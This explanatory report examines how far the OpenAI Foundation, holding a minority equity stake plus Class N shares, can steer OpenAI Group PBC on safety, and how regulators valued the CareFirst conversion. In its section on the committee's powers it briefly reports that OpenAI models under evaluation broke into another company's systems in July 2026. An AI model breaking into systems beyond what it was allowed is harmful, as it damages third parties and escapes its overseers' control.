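# Can a minority foundation steer a converted frontier AI company?

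## Conversions, foundations and the OpenAI case: background

A nonprofit conversion moves a nonprofit's business into a company that can pay investors. Many American hospitals and health insurers have converted since the 1980s. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, completed its own conversion in October 2025 and calls it a recapitalization. The transaction left a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company's stock and the right to appoint the company's directors. Such an owner's ability to change what the company does, especially on safety, depends partly on charity law and partly on how companies separate financial stakes from control.

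### Charitable assets and their guardian

A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its services, run a surplus and pay its staff well, but nobody holds shares in it or may take the surplus for themselves. A charitable nonprofit must also use its property for a stated purpose, regardless of who manages it. If the directors of a charity hospital close it, they cannot divide the proceeds among themselves, and what is left must go to another charity with a similar purpose. Property restricted in this way is called a charitable asset.

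If the managers of an ordinary company give away its property, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and courts seldom let its beneficiaries, who may be scattered or not yet born, bring a case. American states therefore rely on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to enforce the tie between a charity's property and its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". The attorney general can sue to protect them. "We are not shy to go into the courtroom," Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said of her office, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a commentary by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.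 The threat is strongest before a deal closes, when a suit could still stop it.

### What happens in a conversion

Nonprofits convert mostly because they need capital. They can borrow and accept gifts, but they cannot sell shares. A company can.

A nonprofit's assets stay committed to charity when it converts to a for-profit. Whoever takes over the business has to pay what it is worth, and the payment goes to a charity called a conversion foundation. This may be a new body or, as at OpenAI, the old nonprofit under a new name. If the payment is in cash, the foundation can invest the money, make grants and have nothing more to do with the business. If it is in stock, the foundation becomes a part-owner, often with nearly all its wealth in one company.

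States review conversions mainly because a nonprofit may be sold for less than it is worth. If a nonprofit insurer is worth $1 billion and the new company pays $600 million for it, $400 million of charitable property passes to the company's other shareholders, who may include the managers who arranged the sale.

Most precedents come from health care, because many American hospitals and insurers began as charities. In 1929 Baylor University, whose hospital in Dallas was short of paying patients, offered the city's teachers 21 days of hospital care a year for $6. Within five years the plan covered more than 23,000 people. Hospitals elsewhere started similar plans, which became Blue Cross. By the end of the 1930s about half the states had passed laws for such plans, and many of those laws required the plans to organize as charities. Of 39 plans in one early count, 22 had started with capital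 from hospitals, nearly all of which were nonprofit, and six with money from a local foundation or community fund.

These details come from Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield*, a history that the advocacy group compiled to support a legal argument. In 1994 the plans' national association voted to let its members become for-profit corporations. Some plans then denied that they had ever been charities, which would have excused them from setting anything aside when they converted. Consumer Reports argues that their origins prove they were charities. The plans could have replied that by the 1990s most of their money had come from premiums, which subscribers pay for a service, and very little from gifts. There was no need for this argument about OpenAI, which had from its first day described itself as a nonprofit working for humanity.

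Otherwise the health cases resemble OpenAI's quite closely. State officials had to judge what a nonprofit's business was worth, as California's did with Blue Cross of California. They also had to decide who would receive the payment and, if it was in stock, what the recipient could do with the shares. But regulators of health conversions often wanted the foundation to be independent of the company, whereas the attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's plan wanted the charity to stay in charge.

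### Equity and votes

Equity is a claim on a company's value. Someone with 10 percent of the equity gets a tenth of any dividend, and a tenth of the price if someone buys the whole company. A vote is a say in the company's decisions, chiefly the choice of directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. An ordinary share carries both, but a company can separate them.

A company's charter can separate voting power from economic ownership. If a company issues 90 shares with no vote and 10 shares with one vote each, whoever holds the 10 has a tenth of the value and all of the votes. Many technology founders have a milder version of this arrangement, holding shares with ten votes each while the public's shares carry one. An owner can also keep the value without the votes, for instance by placing shares in a voting trust, where a trustee votes them by rules fixed in advance. So knowing that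 someone has a minority stake in a company's value isn't enough to tell whether they control it.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the recapitalization

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers including Sam Altman and Elon Musk committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI (2024) later reported that donors gave $137 million in cash, plus computing credits.

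This was far less than the laboratory came to want. By 2019 its leaders thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take something like $10 billion. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a limit, and everything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

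This was already half a conversion in the sense given above, because most of the staff now worked for a company that could pay investors up to a limit. The arrangement also sharply separated equity from votes. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, an explanatory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Microsoft came to hold a 49 percent economic interest in the subsidiary, but neither it nor any other investor got control in return.

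The arrangement came under strain after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI then began to consider structures that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control. In its December 2024 plan, it argued that investors wanted conventional equity at the scale of capital it now needed. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Fortune (2025) traces the form to a 2013 Delaware law and notes that such companies choose widely varying purposes; the online education platform Coursera is one of them. Under the plan, the converted subsidiary would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a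 familiar sort of conversion foundation, very rich and with no part in running the business. Not For Private Gain objected that such a nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, after news that a change was coming, and she worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Nonprofits, labor advocates and civil-rights groups formed Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The coalition wanted to know whether assets built up for the public would stay in public use.

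On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and credited the change to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The nonprofit would also become a large shareholder. The company still planned to remove the profit caps and have everyone hold ordinary stock. Altman said a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a field with many.

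The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, after Delaware had issued a statement of no objection and California had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (together, the "2025 agreements"). The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta told Fortune that his office had won concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Despite its new name, the OpenAI Foundation still counts as a public charity under American tax law, for reasons the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* Private foundations typically get their money from one donor and face limits on how much of a business they may own.

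### Who owns what

The equity was divided as follows at closing. The dollar figures assume the whole company was worth $500 billion, the value implied by the Foundation's reported share.

| Holder | Share of equity | Approximate value | Appoints directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Yes, all of them |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | No |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion | No |

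OpenAI's *Our structure* gives these percentages and describes the special rights that let the Foundation control the board. Those rights attach to Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Microsoft therefore could not name any directors, even though it owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did.

The Foundation gave up its claim to profit above the 100-fold cap, which would have gone to the nonprofit under the old terms, as described in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. It now holds stock that gains or loses value along with other shareholders' stock. As a partial replacement for the old claim, it also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

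The value of the stake has risen quickly. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, put it at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), written on the day of the closing. By 31 December 2025 it was about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares, presumably the warrant. About a sixth of the total was therefore an estimate of the possible future value of shares the Foundation does not yet own.

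The funding rounds of 2026 made the Foundation's stake more valuable but, very probably, a smaller percentage of the company. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $110 billion investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, and put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion. New investors receive new shares, which reduces the percentage held by anyone who does not buy. If the Foundation held 26 percent before that round and bought nothing, it held 26 × 730/840, or about 22.6 percent, afterward. Its right to appoint directors does not depend on the percentage. In November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money again at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). At that valuation, each percentage point of the company is worth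 $12.5 billion.

### What it means to steer, and with what

Steering a company means making it take a different decision from the one its management would have taken alone. If the Foundation's directors approve a product that the managers already wanted to release, they haven't steered the company, however much formal power they have. Steering is hard to detect because we rarely know what management would have decided alone. When there is no record of open conflict, the owner may have no influence, the owner and managers may agree, or the managers may drop certain plans early because they expect a refusal. The clearest evidence is an open disagreement with a known outcome, and there are few of those.

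An owner with a minority stake has four levers with which to steer.

One way for an owner to steer a company is to choose and remove its directors. This power affects everything the company does, because the board can replace the chief executive, but it is blunt. An owner who dismisses a director over one product release disturbs the whole company and still has to find a successor who would decide differently. The power also works poorly when the same people sit on both the owner's board and the company's, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do.

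A veto over particular acts is a more precise form of control, because the holder can block one decision without replacing the managers. Vetoes are the most common of what lawyers call reserved powers, which let a part-owner block or take certain decisions alone, whatever its share of the equity. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt the release of a model. A veto cannot force managers to do something they don't want to do, and it is useless if the holder learns of an act too late to stop it.

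Access to information is also a means of influence, although by itself it changes no decision. The 2025 agreements give the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the right to observe the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors. Owners who depend on management for information will mostly see the problems that management has noticed and chosen to report.

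A large shareholder's remaining source of influence is the choice to sell or keep its stake. It can refuse a takeover bid, or sell to a buyer with other plans for the company. It can also threaten to sell, which managers dislike because a big sale depresses the share price. But a charity has a standing reason to sell, because prudent trustees do not like to keep nearly all its assets in one stock. Where votes are attached to the shares, each sale reduces the charity's voting power.

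Keeping its stake means the Foundation can lose money by being cautious. Taylor presents the link between the company's success and the Foundation's wealth as a strength, because a more valuable company means more money for grants. But suppose the Foundation still owns a fifth of a company worth $1.25 trillion, and it halts a release and the share price falls by 1 percent. It would lose $2.5 billion on paper, about sixty times the $41 million that EconoTimes reports it gave away in 2025. This doesn't show that its directors would let such a loss sway them, but an owner with the same right to appoint the board and no equity would not face the choice. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027 as planned, the share price will make the Foundation's paper losses public every trading day.

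## What the legal documents let the OpenAI Foundation do

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company comes almost entirely from its special rights. Its 26 percent of the equity is very valuable but would give it little influence on its own.

### What 26 percent would give by itself

The voting rule determines how many directors a minority shareholder can elect. Suppose a company has ten board seats and 100 shares, of which the Foundation holds 26. Under ordinary voting, the default in Delaware, each share gives its owner one vote for each seat. If the other shareholders unite behind one slate, their candidates win all ten seats by 74 votes to 26. A holder with 49 shares would also lose every seat against a united slate.

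Cumulative voting, which a Delaware company may adopt in its charter, lets a shareholder give all its votes to one candidate or divide them among several. Each share still carries ten votes, so the Foundation has 260 and the other shareholders have 740. If the Foundation gives 130 votes to each of two candidates, the others can keep one of them off the board only by giving more than 130 votes to each of nine candidates, which takes more than 1,170 votes. If it divides its votes equally among three candidates, each gets about 87, and the others can defeat one of them by giving more than that to each of eight candidates, which takes about 694 votes. The Foundation is therefore sure of two seats but not a third.

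In general, a holder with a fraction *s* of the votes is sure of the largest whole number of seats below *s* × (*N* + 1), where *N* is the size of the board. With 26 percent of the votes and a ten-seat board, the Foundation is sure of two seats, since 0.26 × 11 is 2.86. It would lose one of these seats through new share issues only if they cut its stake to 2/11, or about 18 percent. But two directors out of ten can only ask questions and record objections, and cannot dismiss a chief executive.

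Shareholders also have some rights outside elections. Any shareholder of a Delaware corporation can demand to see its books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Holders of at least 2 percent of the stock can sue to enforce this duty. The Foundation would easily qualify, but it would probably lose such a suit, because the law accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. In May 2025, while OpenAI and the two states were still negotiating, Not For Private Gain objected that under these default duties the directors would not have to put the mission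 first unless the charter required it.

### Class N shares

OpenAI's terms are much more generous to the Foundation than that. The fullest public text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's conditions match it almost clause by clause. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. In the ten-seat example, it would fill all ten seats.

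While it holds those shares, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can do any of six things:

1. change its corporate governance guidelines;
2. change the article of its charter that states the mission;
3. sell itself or its material assets;
4. issue more Class N shares;
5. issue or create stock that can vote on the election of directors, apart from certain issues of Class B common stock;
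6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder in particular.

Most of this list protects the Foundation's own position. If the Foundation couldn't veto new stock that can elect directors, for example, the company could create such stock and sell it to an investor. The vetoes over the mission and over a sale do more than that, because they let the Foundation stop a buyer from taking OpenAI's models to a company with no comparable safety committee.

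The list does not cover everyday business, so the company can raise money by selling ordinary shares, set its prices, choose which products to build and lobby against a bill without asking the Foundation. The Foundation can steer these decisions only through the directors it appoints, unless it can present them as safety matters.

The Foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either, since that is up to the company's board. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, reports that the bylaws of October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to agree to a dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company's board now has nine members, including Altman. Six of the other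 eight would have to vote to dismiss him, so three could keep him in office.

The Foundation could get around this by replacing the three holdouts. If its board acts by simple majority, six of its eleven directors would have to agree. Seven would remain without Altman and the holdouts, so the plan could narrowly succeed. But it would mean replacing a third of the company's board to remove one executive, and most of the directors voting for it would be voting out people they serve with on that board.

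### Who else can remove a director

The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its list of commitments. OpenAI writes that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", which is true but leaves open whether anyone else can.

According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director, but the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This removal power would explain the odd exception for Class B stock in the list of vetoes, which makes most sense if that stock already has some vote over who sits on the board.

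At closing the Foundation held 26 percent of the common stock and the other stockholders held 74 percent. To remove a director whom the Foundation voted to protect, the others would have needed 66.7 percent of all the common stock, or nine-tenths of their own shares. They could not have reached that without Microsoft, because the rest of them together held only 47 percent. New share issues make removal a little easier. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation's stake was perhaps 22.3 percent after the funding round that closed in March 2026, in which case the others would need about 86 percent of the remaining stock.

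A successful vote to remove a director would also achieve less than it seems to, because the Foundation fills the empty seat. Shareholders could remove three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation could then appoint three more with the same views. Not For Private Gain still argues that the right to remove directors weakens the Foundation, since investors could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. A director who expects to lose a seat may become more careful about offending investors. Under current ownership, though, the right looks weak, in large part because of the Foundation's ordinary shares.

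### The mission-only clause

Besides letting the Foundation choose directors, the 2025 agreements required the company to add a charter clause under which directors "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. On those issues, directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The clause relies on a section of Delaware's corporation law that lets a charter change the board's usual authority to run the company.

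Suppose tests show a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and a three-month delay for better safeguards would cost $10 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary company could weigh the $10 billion against the risk of harm and lawsuits. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance it against the public benefit. The mission-only clause requires OpenAI's directors to leave the $10 billion out of their decision.

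A director might still bring in financial concerns indirectly, by arguing that lower sales mean less computing power, that a less careful competitor could then reach AGI first, and that humanity would be worse off. The clause permits this argument because it is about the mission. The argument also resembles OpenAI's original case for taking investors' money, which was that the mission needed capital. So the clause rules out some reasons for releasing a model early, but not the early release itself. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the Safety and Security Committee's reasons for its decisions. Without such records, an outsider could hardly tell whether a decision was made for the mission or for money.

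The clause is also limited in scope. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The directors' ordinary balancing duty applies to those decisions.

### The committee's approval right

The mission-only clause governs how directors reason, but the power to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, this remains a committee of the Foundation, outside the company. It oversees the company's safety and security processes for developing and deploying models. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

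That last provision means the committee does not have to show that the company broke a rule. Without it, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed.

The public does not know how far these powers extend. Three documents would settle most of it, and OpenAI has published none of them:

- the contract that creates the approval right;
- the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority, which the memorandum preserves;
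- whatever definition of "safety and security" OpenAI uses in practice.

The memorandum only partly defines safety and security matters, by including the committee's own actions and decisions. This helps if the committee has already taken up a question, but it does not settle what management must bring to the committee. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. Such a contract could count as a security matter or as a sale. Closing a safety team, or giving testers two weeks instead of six, could likewise count as a safety matter or as a business decision.

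It is also unclear how early the committee can step in. Its oversight covers development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. Training and internal testing happen before release and carry their own risks. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, for example, were still being evaluated. The text can be read broadly, so that "mitigation measures" include a pause in training, or narrowly, so that the committee can do no more than halt a release.

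A power to approve also differs from a power to halt, because a silent or overworked committee holds up a release that needs its approval but not one it can only halt. The memorandum's wording suggests a power to approve. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes a different default in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for judging dangerous capabilities. There, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the recapitalization, and by September 2026 it still did not mention the committee's power to require mitigation. Anyone who relied on the framework alone would think that the committee steps in only in exceptional cases. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally delayed models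 twice, so its power works in some form.

### Information, staff and overlapping directors

A committee of part-time directors can use these powers only if it knows what the company is doing. Its chair may observe meetings of the company's board and that board's committees, and receives any additional material the directors get on AI and AGI safety. The chair cannot be a director of the company, has no vote there, and learns only what reaches the company's board.

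The clause on services may prove more useful. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. But any access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value, which presumably rules out publishing them.

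On a generous reading, this would let the committee borrow a team of engineers, at the company's expense, to test a model independently of the people who built it. That would largely answer Not For Private Gain's objection that part-time directors cannot oversee thousands of employees. By September 2026, the organization had seen no public sign that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company. The services contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation has asked for any staff.

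The weakest part of the arrangement is the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of closing, the Foundation had to have a second director, besides the committee's chair, who serves only on its own board. It met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The other nine of its eleven directors also direct the company, so when the Foundation's board considers removing a company director, nine of the eleven people deciding are company directors themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of OpenAI's first year under the California memorandum, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum on nonprofit control "but not the intent".

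Other terms are meant to manage this overlap. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Both safeguards therefore depend partly on the company the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

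### What the attorneys general can do

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to report to the public, so this is a gain, although the company writes the report and the memorandum does not list what it must contain. The memorandum also gives the state a continuing role by requiring members of a Foundation board committee to be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company managers to be available every quarter.

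The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for them. The 21 days do not start if the notice omits material facts.

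This gives California advance notice of the transaction but no veto. If the state objected, it would have to go to court, probably in a hurry. Three weeks is a short time to evaluate the sale of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the state would already know something about the company from its quarterly meetings with managers. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California also made its promise not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, and reserved its rights. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, which shows that it is willing to litigate.

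The attorneys general can influence the company's safety decisions mostly through the Foundation, whose directors owe duties to its mission and to the public. Not For Private Gain argues that the states could act against them if they left in place a company board that was undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no power over the board or model releases, so the states would have had nothing to supervise. By the same logic, any change that weakens the Foundation's rights over the company also weakens the states' ability to intervene.

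The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from its legal charter, and use it in carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this requirement a key concession, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

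### Selling the stock, surrendering the shares

Because the appointment right comes with the Class N shares, the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) presents this as a risk to investors, who would be buying into a company whose controlling charity might have no financial stake in it. For safety it is an advantage, since the Foundation would no longer lose money by halting a release.

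Selling its stock would weaken the Foundation's protection, though, because it could no longer vote those shares against removing directors. The other shareholders could then remove directors with two-thirds of the stock, whereas at closing they needed nine-tenths of the stock the Foundation did not own. They could also do it without Microsoft if nearly everyone else agreed. The Foundation could still refill the seats and so keep control, but the other shareholders could harass it more easily.

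A bigger gap is that the Foundation can give up its Class N shares. The memorandum leaves that decision, "if ever", to the Foundation's board, nine of whose eleven members also sit on the company's board. The Foundation would then lose its right to appoint directors and its six vetoes, because each lasts only while it holds the shares. The company could then ask its ordinary shareholders to amend the mission-only clause.

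The list of events that require 21 days' notice does not mention the Foundation surrendering its power to appoint the whole board. A state lawyer would say that this is a change of control, which is on the list, and that seems the better reading. The directors would also have to explain how the surrender served the mission, since control of a company worth a trillion dollars is a valuable charitable asset, and a court could hold them to that duty. Still, the drafters could easily have included the word "relinquish" in the notice clause, and they did not.

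### What a stock listing could change

OpenAI is preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. On 8 June 2026 it confidentially filed draft papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. The company wanted the option of an early listing but thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out in private (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027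 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

None of the six vetoes mentions a listing. But companies usually rewrite their charters when they go public, and any change that hurt the Class N holder in particular would need the Foundation's written consent. A change that took away the right to appoint directors, or materially cut the other Class N rights, would also trigger the notice to California. Under these terms, the company can't use a listing to strip the Foundation of control against its will. The danger is that bankers or investors ask for weaker rights and the Foundation's board agrees. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will both survive the listing.

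Listing would also let ordinary investors sue over the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, only holders of 2 percent can sue, which at the reported $1.25 trillion valuation means owning $25 billion of stock. Once a company lists, $2 million of stock is enough. Some of the new plaintiffs might argue that the directors had neglected the public benefit. Others would more likely argue that the directors had neglected the shareholders, but on safety decisions the mission-only clause should defeat that claim. The outcome could therefore depend on which decisions counted as safety decisions. OpenAI has not published a definition, so a court might have to supply one.

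Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that includes Bracy and Aguilar, has written to the SEC to ask that OpenAI fully disclose the risks in its governance and their possible cost to investors. Bracy and Aguilar want the agency to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. They argue that this would protect investors, but disclosure would also help people concerned about safety. American securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to file its charter, bylaws and material contracts. If the committee's approval contract and the services agreement count as material, the listing could make public the documents that critics have been requesting since 2025.

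Anthropic, which makes Claude, went through this in November 2026, and its prospectus describes another way to separate control from money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors through a single share with no economic value and no expiry date. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven founders hold another single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic also has Class N stock, but its Class N shares have economic value and almost no votes, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. On paper the OpenAI Foundation is stronger than the Trust. It names every director and has a committee that can halt a release, whereas Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker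 that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to Anthropic's board. But the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, while the Foundation has most of its wealth in OpenAI.

### How the parties read the terms

OpenAI says the Foundation "continues to control" the company and calls the structure the strongest mission-focused governance in its industry. Jennings said that it "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta promised to watch closely whether OpenAI stays true to its charitable mission, which suggests he did not expect the legal documents to be enough on their own.

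Critics disagree about how much the states won. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, but that directors who sit on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's purpose. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

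Weissman's objection is about conduct, and no clause could answer it. The nonprofit's board did impose its will once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. It had full legal authority to do so, but pressure from staff and investors forced it to reverse the decision within days. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not safety concerns, so the episode is poor evidence of how the board would handle a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a legal right to dismiss someone can fail when employees and investors refuse to go along.

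Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal first to the company, the power to appoint its board through the Class N shares would mainly protect those directors from Microsoft and the other large shareholders. Companies often create special voting rights to keep founders in charge, and in February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering such rights for its nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk.

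## What regulators' valuation files show about price and control

A buyer who wants to run a company usually pays extra for votes that can defeat a takeover. When a nonprofit converts, state officials have to decide whether the price paid to the charity included this premium. Their files contain bankers' estimates, rival bids and sworn testimony, which are far better evidence of what the charity was paid than of its influence over the company.

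### Pricing a company that has no shares

A nonprofit has no share price, so an appraiser has to estimate what its shares would fetch if they existed. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) explains in its report on the insurer CareFirst that state law lets regulators value a nonprofit as if it had voting stock and anyone could buy all of it. They may also consider its earnings, its net assets and "a control premium, if any". Under the California Health and Safety Code's *Section 1399.72* (2017), a converting health plan must set aside its fair market value for charity.

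CareFirst ran the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. In November 2001 it agreed to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, a California insurer, for $1.3 billion. Maryland hired the investment firm Blackstone to check the price, and Blackstone's *Valuation Report on CareFirst, Inc* (2003) shows nearly every step of the calculation.

Blackstone valued CareFirst by looking at what investors were paying for similar companies. Listed Blue Cross insurers traded at about 13 times their annual profit. CareFirst's profit for 2002, at the tax rate it would pay as an ordinary company, was about $83 million. At 12 to 14 times that profit, CareFirst would be worth between $1.0 billion and $1.16 billion. Blackstone repeated the calculation with five other measures of earnings and settled on a range of $1.05 billion to $1.2 billion.

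The control premium is the amount a buyer will pay for the whole company above what its shares would fetch in small lots, because that buyer can also replace its managers, cut its costs or merge it with another company.

Suppose a nonprofit's shares would sell for $100 million in small lots, but a buyer who wanted control would pay $125 million. If the state lets new owners buy the company for $100 million, they can resell it the next day for $125 million and keep $25 million that should have gone to charity. This can happen without false accounts, because $100 million is a correct estimate of what the shares would fetch in small lots.

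Blackstone examined 19 bids for insurers between 1996 and 2002 to choose a premium for CareFirst. The bids were 7 to 46 percent above the previous day's share price, averaging 22 percent. Blackstone added 20 to 30 percent to its valuation of CareFirst, or $210 million to $360 million. With the premium and some tax credits included, the valuation was $1.31 billion to $1.62 billion.

Appraisers can also value a company by looking at what buyers paid for similar ones. Those prices already include payment for control, so the appraiser adds no premium. Blackstone relied mostly on three recent purchases of Blue Cross companies and arrived at a value of $1.50 billion to $1.81 billion.

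An appraiser can also value a business without looking at other companies, by forecasting the cash it will produce. This method is called discounted cash flow. Later cash counts for less, because the owner has to wait for it and may not get it. The appraiser then adds what the business should be worth at the end of the forecast. CareFirst's managers forecast $50 million of cash for 2003, rising to $87.5 million for 2007. Discounted at 11.5 percent a year, the five amounts add up to about $240 million, but the estimate based on them was $1.525 billion, so most of the value rested on assumptions about the years after 2007.

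The result also depends heavily on growth. The managers expected profits to grow by 15 percent a year. At 10 percent, the company's average since 1997, the same calculation gives $1.25 billion. Blackstone used the managers' figures without independently verifying them. Relying on managers' forecasts is a weak point in any conversion, because managers who expect to own shares in the new company gain if the appraiser accepts a low forecast.

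A particular buyer may also expect savings that no other buyer could make. WellPoint thought it could cut CareFirst's overheads by $70 million a year by 2007. Blackstone added half the value of the changes WellPoint planned, as though the buyer and the charity would split the gain.

| Method | Estimate for CareFirst, February 2003 |
|---|---|
| Similar listed companies, plus control premium | $1.31–1.62 billion |
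| Prices in past takeovers | $1.50–1.81 billion |
| Discounted cash flow | $1.25–1.53 billion |
| Discounted cash flow, plus half of the buyer's improvements | $1.52–1.95 billion |
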